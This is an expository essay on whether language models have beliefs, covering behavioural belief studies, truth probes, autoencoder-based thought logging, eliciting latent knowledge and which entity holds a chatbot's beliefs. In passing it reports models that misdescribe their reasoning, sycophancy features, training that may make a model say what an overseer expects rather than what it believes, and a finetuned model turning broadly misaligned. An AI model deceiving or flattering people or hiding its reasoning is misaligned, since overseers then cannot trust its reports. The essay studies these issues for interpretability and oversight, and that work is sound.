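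People are inconsistent too. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes a talk on how models make medical decisions, where an audience member objected to the speaker's use of the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but we still need to know how much inconsistency would rule out having beliefs.

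Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reveals imperfectly. If a model has a degree of belief in a claim, one number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that claim.

### One number and sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's study, from September 2026, covers nine models and three kinds of case. In the medical cases, a model receives the profile of a real patient, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second kind comes from Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown fact is whether a certain player is a werewolf. The third kind comes from social science experiments, and the model has to predict which of two conditions gave the higher average result. The study used 500 cases of each kind, and they asked for 16 outputs on every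 case.

| Output | Number | In the kidney cases |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | The probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice among five answers | 2 | From "very unlikely" to "very likely"; which range contains the probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
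| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The three numerical examples in the last rows are equivalent. If p is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one has a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

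They then fitted a statistical model to each language model's answers. Let zᵢ be the degree of belief about case i, a number between 0 and 1, and let aᵢⱼ be the answer to question j about that case. They assume that

zᵢ ~ P(η)
aᵢⱼ | zᵢ ~ Fⱼ(zᵢ), independently for j = 1, …, 16.

Here P(η) describes how the degrees of belief are spread over the cases, and Fⱼ describes how answers to question j depend on the degree of belief. Independence means that once we know zᵢ, one answer doesn't help us predict another.

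A single number could encode any behaviour whatever if the Fⱼ were complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder keep them simple. For a yes-or-no decision,

logit Pr(aᵢⱼ = 1 | zᵢ) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(zᵢ), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The point at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely is logit⁻¹(−αⱼ/βⱼ). If αⱼ = 2.77 and βⱼ = 2, for instance, that point is 0.2. Such a model would say yes about 16 per cent of the time when zᵢ is 0.1, and about 88 per cent of the time when it is 0.4.

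For the numerical probability they use

aᵢⱼ | zᵢ ~ Beta(zᵢφ, (1 − zᵢ)φ),

a distribution with mean zᵢ, so that the stated probability is right on average about the degree of belief. The larger φ is, the closer the stated figures are to zᵢ. For a choice among five ordered answers, with k = 1, …, 4,

logit Pr(aᵢⱼ ≤ k | zᵢ) = τⱼₖ − βⱼ logit(zᵢ),

where the τⱼₖ are the cut-off points between answers.

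Smolin and Wilder fitted all this on part of the data and tested it on held-out cases. In one test they inferred zᵢ from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. In another they used the decisions to predict the answers about probability. They report two scores. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

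For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained variance was between 60 and 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower. Their answers also tended to be yes more often as zᵢ rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy, whereas the strongest models' answers switched almost cleanly from no to yes at a fixed value of zᵢ. Using two hidden numbers per case or more flexible curves did not detectably improve the statistical model.

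The predictions also carried over to new settings. For this test Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate αⱼ and βⱼ with a shared rule,

logit Pr(aᵢⱼ = 1 | zᵢ) = α + β[logit(zᵢ) − logit(τⱼ)],

where τⱼ is now the threshold that the instructions imply. They fitted it on two of the three ways of posing a decision and predicted the third, then did the same with the three kinds of case, and finally with both at once. For the most capable models, explained variance stayed at roughly 60 to 80 per cent. Predictions for weaker models got significantly worse.

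Asking a capable model for a probability is a good way to measure its degree of belief. For the best models, that one answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer guide for weak models, which also treated equivalent decisions differently and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, were largely free of such effects. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, since their decisions all vary with the same hidden number, but that they don't reliably convert that number into a stated probability or follow the rule in the instructions.

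### Branching from the same reasoning

Models often write out reasoning before they answer, and chance affects what they write. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether the degree of belief depends on the reasoning as well as on the case. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases of each kind. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without being asked to settle on a probability. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities for each model and kind of case.

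If the reasoning made no difference, two answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be no more alike than two that didn't. In fact they were noticeably more alike. For a given case, the share of the variation that depends on the reasoning is

ICC = variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance,

and it was typically around 0.5. About half the variation in stated probability thus came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

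They repeated the experiment with 20 pieces of reasoning per case and all 16 outputs. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, so the model's degree of belief was partly stable. But answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes by a wide margin.

### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. How defensible that denial is depends on the theory of belief.

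An interpretationist has the least reason to doubt that language models have beliefs. The results are close to what Goldstein and Lederman's condition requires, at least for capable models and single decisions. The sceptic's best argument is that the condition is too easy to meet. A spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk from their profile and then apply any threshold it is given. That one risk figure would perfectly predict all its answers, but few people would say the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. The interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet has a simple and complete explanation that doesn't mention belief, while we have no such explanation of a language model that can also play Werewolf and forecast the results of experiments.

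In the branching experiment, all the branches for a given case shared a patient profile, but the model's answers agreed more closely when the branches also shared the reasoning. This is evidence against a sceptic's suspicion that the answers agree only because the model works from the same profile every time.

For a representationalist, the study leaves the main question open, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the number zᵢ from a model's answers and did not look for it in the activations. The predictive success of zᵢ makes it more likely that some internal state plays this role, but a model might also reach each answer by a different process and be consistent only in its results. Researchers have to examine the model's internal states directly to find out.

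Schwitzgebel could say that capable models have degrees of belief* about kidney disease, since their direct answers and their decisions are consistent with each other. Whether they have beliefs in his full sense depends on whether they are conscious, which consistent answers about patients would not establish, however many there were. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models have what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs than that they have beliefs.

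The study also gave the models little opportunity to show what they wanted apart from following instructions, which matters on almost any theory of belief. Interpretationists, for example, attribute beliefs and desires together. For most of the decisions, the prompts gave a threshold, a payoff or how bad one mistake was relative to another. A better test would let a model decide for itself how bad it is to miss a case of kidney disease, then check whether it weighed the two possible mistakes the same way when the prompt described the decision differently.

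## Recording a language model's attitudes from its internal states

Smolin and Wilder estimated models' degrees of belief from their answers alone. Researchers can also look inside a language model, because they have access to every weight and activation. Chalmers proposes using this access for "thought logging", or keeping a running record of a system's attitudes, or at least the important ones. A second system would compile the log from the first system's weights, activations, inputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings.

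Chalmers gives the example of a chess program. With times added, part of its log might be:

| Time | Attitude | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | I win this game |
| 2 | Judgment, 80 per cent confident | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| 3 | Goal | I move the queen to f8 |

A list of active concepts would not be enough to fill in the last column. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The content doesn't determine the attitude either. A system that represents a certain group as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal. Without the times, we also couldn't tell whether the system had changed its mind or held contradictory beliefs at once.

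David Lewis suggested a similar format in 1974 for describing the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl. Each entry would record a belief or desire, its degree, the time at which Karl has it, and its content, given as what a sentence expresses in a certain context. The context is needed for indexicals such as "today".

No log could be complete, because a system has infinitely many implicit beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting researchers search for the ones they want. A log of active judgments would resemble Geach's countable series of thoughts. He would also like to add "reason logging", which links an attitude to the earlier ones that produced it. With these links, we could tell whether the system had inferred a conclusion from the premises or merely reached it after them.

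### Where to look

Chalmers's rough proposal was that a network has its standing attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. An experiment he describes, by Meng and colleagues (2022), fits the part about weights. Their model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer did this, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restoration brought "Paris" back. Apart from the very end of the computation, restoring a middle layer had the most effect. When they retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which a person with the new belief presumably would do.

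Information from earlier in a conversation fits the proposal less well. If a user says in their first message that the bakery is closed, that information isn't stored in the weights, and it needn't be active while the model answers later messages about something else, such as a birthday card.

The model can still use the news when the user asks where to buy bread, because a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones (Herrmann and Levinstein 2025, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied short texts about the colours of objects and concluded that a model re-reads the colour from the text when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. The news about the bakery is thus available without being active, like a standing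 belief, but only while the message stays in the context. A dispositionalist could count it as a short-lived standing belief, but a logging system that searched only the weights for standing attitudes would miss it.

### Reading truth from activations

The most direct way to look for beliefs is to train a truth probe:

1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
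2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token.
3. They train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels "true" and "false" from the activations. The probe never receives the statements themselves.
4. They test it on statements that it did not meet in training.

A typical probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

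where h is the list of activations and training sets the numbers w and b. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, with w = (1, 2) and b = −1. A statement with activations (1, 1) would score 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, and the probe would give it an 88 per cent chance of being true. One with activations (−1, 0) would score −2 and get 12 per cent. The numbers in w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along it look more likely to be true.

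A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers can test whether it does by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and seeing if the model's answers change, as in the experiment with Othello-GPT.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief. It can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and probes have had trouble with all four.

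*Accuracy* means that the representation should mostly be right about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained very accurate probes on statements without negations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to chance. The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

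Adding negations to the training set is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can label only settled claims, and most settled claims are also easy to check online and widely believed. A probe might therefore have learned to detect whether most Westerners believe a claim rather than whether it is true.

*Coherence.* A model that believes a statement should disbelieve its negation, and rewording the statement should make no difference. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of probabilities must satisfy

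P(even) + P(odd) = 1.

Burns and colleagues (2022) used a coherence condition to train probes without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein found the results fragile, and argue that coherence is too weak to identify belief, because what most Westerners believe may be roughly coherent too.

Uniformity means that the same representation should work for cities, numbers and job candidates. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence against this even among statements about cities, where the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) cites later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the statement is positive or negative.

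This could explain why the early probes failed on negations. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negative one. A probe that draws on both directions has a score of roughly

score = at + bts.

This is (a + b)t for positive statements, which separates true from false very well, and (a − b)t for negative statements. If a and b are equal, (a − b)t is always zero, so the probe does no better than chance on negative statements.

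Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity requirement is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense, but we would find them very hard to read.

The model should *use* the representation to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, then altered the activations that seemed to represent truth to see whether its answers got worse. Such tests are harder outside simple questions, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. True beliefs would help a model that has the goal of informing us and one that has the goal of deceiving us, but their outputs would differ.

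Friedman and Duede object that a state could do well on these standards without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purposes of action. Throughout a trial, a lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart in a model, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately, which ordinary probing experiments don't do. The distinction matters in practice because truth readings can flip during a conversation.

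### Finding whole propositions

Researchers have to supply each statement that they test with a truth probe. A log should also include contents that nobody thought to ask about, so researchers need some way to read those contents from the activations.

Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Ghana. A list of the names and countries active in its internal states would be the same if the two had swapped homes. With five people and five countries, the same list would fit 120 different pairings. The model must somehow track which country goes with which person, and researchers call this binding.

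Chalmers describes a method from Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses several probes. One detects names and another detects countries. A third, the binding probe, matches names to countries by comparing their activations within a small part of the activation space where things that belong together have matching values. The method then combines the results into propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This improves on training a separate probe for every proposition, but the researchers still choose the categories and the relation in advance. The method also doesn't reveal the model's attitude to the proposition, since Greg might be a character in a novel.

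Sparse autoencoders need no such list of categories. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few components out of a very large stock:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Each d is a direction in activation space, and nearly all the a's are zero at any moment. Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest set had 34 million components, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One component responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge constantly.

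Recording the active components at every token could give us something like a log of concepts. But just under half of the components seemed to have a clear interpretation, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Some components don't stand for concepts at all. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, but as Chalmers points out, someone can flatter without thinking about flattery. It is also unclear how to get from concepts to propositions, or how to tell a goal from a belief.

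### Descriptions in words

Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. To train such a model, researchers need examples where they already know what the activations contain.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the description can't be checked directly.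 The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

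These descriptions come closer to a thought log than anything else so far, since they are open-ended and can mention plans and suspicions. They also contain made-up details, such as a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a deeper objection. A false description of an activation can still succeed by identifying it, just as "the tired dentist on the balcony" might lead us to the right man even if he is an engineer. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" might be enough to rebuild the activation, whether or not the model is deciding anything.

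The rabbit experiment goes further than rebuilding by showing that the state affects what the model writes. But it doesn't establish which attitude to record. In another experiment, the researchers edited a description so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld observe that the altered state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and that all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

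The reasoning a model writes before answering is easier to read and often includes attitudes as well as contents, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that hints in a prompt could bias a model's answers without being mentioned in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or put mistakes in it, and the answer often stayed the same. Capable models now do more without visible reasoning, so a log based on what they write would leave out more.

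### A character's beliefs

Some of a model's internal states represent what other people think. Steele and colleagues gave models texts in which a character mistakenly believes that a red cup is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked about the character's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. A log should record the first case as "judgment: she believes that the cup is blue" rather than "judgment: the cup is blue".

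To find out how the models distinguish the believed colour from the real one, the researchers copied small components of the activations from one text to another and checked whether the answers changed. They found a component that holds the colour. When they trained such a component to control answers about the character's belief, it controlled answers about reality almost as well, so it doesn't determine whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Separate components, active where the model reads the question, select which one it gives. Removing the component for belief from one model cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

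The study also illustrates why finding information in a model's activations isn't enough to locate the mechanism behind its answer. From the activations at the colour word, a probe could classify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But the component there that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two, so anyone relying on the probe alone would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place.

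Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this is belief. The model may not believe even "the cup is red", since there is no cup and the model may only be tracking what is true in the text. A person can answer questions about a novel in the same way. To attribute the belief to the model, we would need evidence that it relies on the claim outside the story.

### Whether there is one correct log

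The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* presents a more general problem for thought logging, based on Davidson's view that incompatible interpretations may be equally good. If this is true of an AI system, an interpretationist has to say that there is no unique sequence of attitudes to record, and that the log depends on the interpreter's choices.

Suppose a model decides which patients to screen for kidney disease, and nobody has told it how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be its degree of belief that a patient is ill, and let r be how many times worse it considers a missed case than an unnecessary test. It should screen the patient if

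r × p / (1 − p) > 1.

One log records p as 0.3 and r as 4, and another records p as about 0.63 and r as 1. The left-hand side is 12/7 in both cases. If the odds in the second log are four times those in the first for every patient, the two logs will always predict the same decisions. But the first describes a model that believes illness is unlikely and is cautious, while the second describes a model that believes illness is likely.

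We could ask the model for a probability. If the answer is 30 per cent, the first log looks better, because to accept the second we would have to treat the answer as insincere or mistaken. Extra evidence can break some ties, but the objection is that others might remain even with all possible evidence. The abstract argues that this is possible but doesn't claim that it is true of any particular model.

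It offers two solutions, one of which is to reject interpretationism. If a state's content depends on what it carries information about and how the system uses it, facts about the activations might favour one log even when behaviour doesn't. Chalmers is hopeful about such theories but admits that none is complete. Theories based on information do badly with abstract subjects, and theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate.

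The other solution is to constrain interpretation more strictly. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards might work, but we would need a reason to think they are part of what belief is. Uniformity doesn't seem to be, if we want it mainly because it makes beliefs easier to read.

A more modest reply is to log only what all the best interpretations share. The two logs about kidney disease differ in every probability but rank the patients in the same order, so we could leave out the probabilities and record only that the model considers one patient more likely to be ill than another.

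Another approach is to train models to report their beliefs honestly, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad way of doing this can't be guaranteed to work. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

Suppose an engineer trains a model to say whether pieces of computer code are correct by marking its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the model might learn to say either what it believes or what the engineer would conclude. Both policies produce the same answers in training and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may therefore produce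 either. The result is worse if the engineer's marking contains mistakes that follow a pattern the model can learn, because a fully capable system will then always say what the engineer would conclude.

The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour, and it doesn't establish how often such training would fail. It also assumes that the system has definite beliefs, so it isn't an argument for indeterminacy. The model in the example knows whether the code is faulty, and the difficulty is getting it to report this accurately. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing the feedback on the model's internal states instead. Researchers would then need a probe that detects what the model believes about the code rather than what it expects an engineer to say.

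## Which entity would hold a language model's beliefs

To keep a log of attitudes, we have to know whose they are. Anna's log would be hers all year, even if she moved house. With a chatbot, we would first have to decide whose attitudes we were recording. That decision affects how long the attitudes can last, because a belief can't outlast whatever holds it.

Suppose Anna plans Ben's party with a chatbot. She mentions in her first message that the bakery is closed all March, so the chatbot tells her in its sixth reply to order the cake from the supermarket. Meanwhile, the company running the chatbot moves the conversation between three data centres and two models.

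| Reply | Data centre | Model | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Virginia | Small model | Helpful assistant |
| 3 and 4 | Texas | Small model | Helpful assistant |
| 5 | Oregon | Large model | Helpful assistant |
| 6 | Oregon | Large model | "Aura", who says she is conscious |

Anna notices only the last change. If something here believes that the bakery is closed, it could be any of at least five things.

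| Candidate | What it is | Number in this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that an architecture and its weights define | 2 |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running a model | 3, with one machine per data centre |
| Virtual instance | A model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing | 2 |
| Thread | A series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | 1 |
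| Persona | The character a model adopts, counted separately for each model | 3 |

### Chalmers's argument for threads

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thread has the quasi-beliefs a chatbot seems to have. Because he asks about quasi-beliefs, he doesn't need to show first that the chatbot has a mind. He calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has some.

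Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list the five things that Chalmers wants from a candidate:

- *Interactivity:* it really processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to.
- *Persistence:* it lasts through the conversation.
- *Coherence:* its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- *Faithfulness:* the beliefs and desires that we attribute to it in theory are the ones it appears to have.
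- *Unity:* it is a single system.

The model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function, which does nothing until some hardware runs it. It also stays the same when Anna tells the chatbot about the bakery, and its behavior varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits. The hardware in Virginia runs the model, but it stops taking part in the conversation after the second reply. It is also processing other people's conversations at the same time, so its outputs are no more coherent than the model's.

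The virtual instance survives the move to Texas, but a new one begins when the large model takes over in Oregon. To avoid this break, Chalmers defines a thread by what each instance passes on. Let Cₙ be the conversation that instance Iₙ receives, uₙ the user's new message and rₙ the reply. Then Iₙ₊₁ is the successor of Iₙ if the system gives it

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ + uₙ + rₙ.

A thread is a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. Strictly, a thread includes each instance only while it is working on one step, since the same hardware does other work before and after. Chalmers calls the relation between successive instances roughly a "memory" relation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart, which nobody considers unreal just because it may involve computers all over the world.

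The successor relation can branch. If Anna goes back and sends a different third message, the second instance has two successors, much as one of Recanati's mental files could have two continuations. Smolin and Wilder created such branches on purpose by continuing one piece of reasoning several times. If we say that the branches are two threads with a shared beginning, then two believers with exactly the same history were present before Anna changed anything.

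The relation also requires very little. Congdon imagines two companies' models writing alternate words of a reply, and expects the result to be coherent. Each model passes the text to the other, so they form a single thread under Chalmers's definition. The example therefore doesn't support Congdon's conclusion that threads last for only one token, if they exist at all. But if Anna pasted her conversation into a rival company's chatbot, that system would seem to be a successor too, however differently it worked.

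### Birch's argument that nobody persists

In a 2025 paper on AI consciousness, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that chatbots create a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Users feel that one assistant or companion stays with them throughout a conversation, but Birch says each step is a separate processing event. Ten exchanges might involve ten data centres, and a real companion would have to jump between them, knowing in advance where the next message would go. Birch compares the companion to Frodo Baggins, because no lasting thing in the world corresponds to either character.

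This is a good argument against physical instances, which Chalmers also rejects. Birch has a second argument against threads. Many philosophers follow Derek Parfit in thinking that people persist through psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, continuing to believe something or carrying out an intention. Overlapping chains of these connections make up psychological continuity. Birch accepts that each instance might reconstruct the beliefs that someone would plausibly have after the conversation, but he thinks the states before and after a switch between instances would still differ too much for psychological continuity. He imagines a doctor who assures patients that they will have the same doctor at every appointment, because each new doctor will receive a full transcript of the previous appointment.

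*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that two doctors differ in much more than their notes. For example, one may have slept badly or had more coffee. A fair comparison would give the second doctor the same brain and history of experience as the first, and then it is less obvious that the patient has a new doctor. This reply helps with the move from Virginia to Texas, where the weights stay the same, but not with the move to Oregon, where a different model takes over.

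Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character continues even when the model changes. They think Birch is mistaken about where the character is. On their view, it emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each try to predict the other, and is not inside any model.

They begin with a case where they think characters don't have minds. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from what she wants, so an interpretationist might count four minds, one for each player and character. But the players' two minds explain everything that the four would, and they also explain why Callum stops the game to complain that Roberta has broken the rules.

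Keeling and Street conclude that the character a chatbot presents plausibly has a mind of its own. One objection is that the model is only an actor playing the character. Keeling and Street reply that models have no coherent psychology apart from the characters they produce. Another objection is that the user invents the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with a volleyball he calls Wilson. But two users can each predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request and then find out who was right, while two castaways would have no way to test their theories of what Wilson wants.

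This character's beliefs can then depend on its earlier beliefs, even if the model changes. If Anna scolds the assistant in her second message for being condescending, it may apologise more readily in its fifth reply. Keeling and Street compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that one man after another takes on. The character can continue as long as the new model is similar enough to keep playing it.

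The comparison is a little unfortunate, because we would normally attribute beliefs to each of the men and none to the role. Keeling and Street can answer that the men's minds give us a simpler explanation, while there is no mind behind the chatbot's character. But then their argument depends on there being no believer at the level of the instance, and on interpretationism, which they don't try to defend. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that psychological explanations can be useful in the same way even if personas are fictional characters that the model generates. If so, we could still say that the assistant believes the bakery is closed, just as we say that Frodo lived at Bag End.

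### What passes between tokens

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by examining how a model works. When it processes a token, components called attention heads each compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The value carries information, and the key indicates what kind of information it is. The system stores both. At a later token, each head computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the stored keys to decide how much of each value to use. With query q, keys kᵢ, values vᵢ and keys of length d, the head's output at token t is

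w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

If there were only two tokens and their scores q·k/√d were 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output would come mostly from the first token.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and Beckmann and Butlin count 8 heads in each. At token 101, the model can draw on 100 earlier tokens, which gives

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

links to the past, each carrying 128 numbers. The most capable current models are at least twenty times larger.

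There would be just as many links if the text were gibberish, so their total does not show that they are psychological. The attention weights in each head also add up to 1, so with a hundred earlier tokens the average link has a weight of about one per cent or less. To decide whether the links are psychological, we need to know what information they carry.

Beckmann and Butlin's best example is the couplet about the rabbit, which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also studied. Attention carried a feature for "rabbit" forward from the end of the first line, and this feature influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The feature did much of what an intention does, since it formed before the act, guided the act and brought about what it represented.

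This gives them a reason to treat a change of server differently from a change of model. When Anna's conversation moves to Texas, the company could send the stored keys and values too. But that means moving a lot of data, so companies usually run the whole text through the model again. With the same weights and the same text, the model produces almost exactly the same keys and values. The large model in Oregon can't use the small model's keys and values, because they make sense only with the small model's weights. It has to build its own from the text, and these may have different contents. If the switch came just after the words "His hunger", the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

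Beckmann and Butlin conclude that Anna is probably dealing with two minds in succession, one for each model. They also mention a reading on which each server hosts its own virtual instance, which would make three minds.

Birch and Congdon point out that many models send different tokens through different sub-networks, which might seem to break up even a virtual instance. Beckmann and Butlin reply that these sub-networks share attention layers, so the routing does not affect the links between tokens.

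### Whether the links are psychological connections

Birch could point out that the stored keys and values contain nothing new, since anyone with the weights could compute them from the transcript. But a psychological connection depends on what causes what, and while the system in Virginia is writing a reply, the values it stored for Anna's word "closed" can directly affect a word sixty tokens later.

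In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether stored values matter. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They then altered the stored keys and values for the assistant's replies by about 15 per cent along one direction, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. The model was therefore relying on its stored states, not just reconstructing its character from the text.

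So within one server there are causal links of roughly the right kind, and a few of them carry something like an intention or a belief. The move to Texas is harder to assess. If the system in Virginia had a belief-like state about the bakery, the system in Texas has an almost identical one. But the first state did not cause the second. Anna's message caused both, which is more like rereading the notice on the bakery door each morning than remembering it.

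Beckmann and Butlin suggest that continuity is "interrupted but not broken" in such cases, because the earlier states generated the transcript from which the later ones come. The earlier states did generate the model's own words, so if the second reply mentioned that the bakery was closed, the state in Virginia helped to produce the state in Texas. But the transcript also includes Anna's messages, which the model did not write, so the explanation fails for those.

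Perry required an unbroken causal path in the mind, so by his standard the belief about the bakery ends with the move to Texas unless the company sends the stored values. Parfit allowed psychological connections to have any cause, but the earlier state still has to be among the causes. An interpretationist would see no break, because Anna receives the same replies either way.

We need the causal requirement to distinguish keeping a belief from acquiring it again from the same source. It may seem absurd, though, that the requirement makes a belief's survival depend on whether a company finds it cheaper to copy numbers or to recalculate them.

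### Personas and the evidence for them

Aura's appearance in the sixth reply is a problem for the virtual instance view. The large model ran in Anna's conversation for both the fifth and sixth replies, but no single set of beliefs and desires explains the two replies well. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider dividing minds by persona, which they define as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character.

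Some of their evidence comes from persona vectors. Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it. They averaged the activations in each condition and took the difference:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. These vectors help explain why training on one narrow task can change a model's whole character. In an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), a model that had learned to answer a coding question with a command for deleting files also named Hitler as its ideal dinner guest. The model can't have learned about dinner guests from that command, so the training more plausibly moved it towards a character it could already produce.

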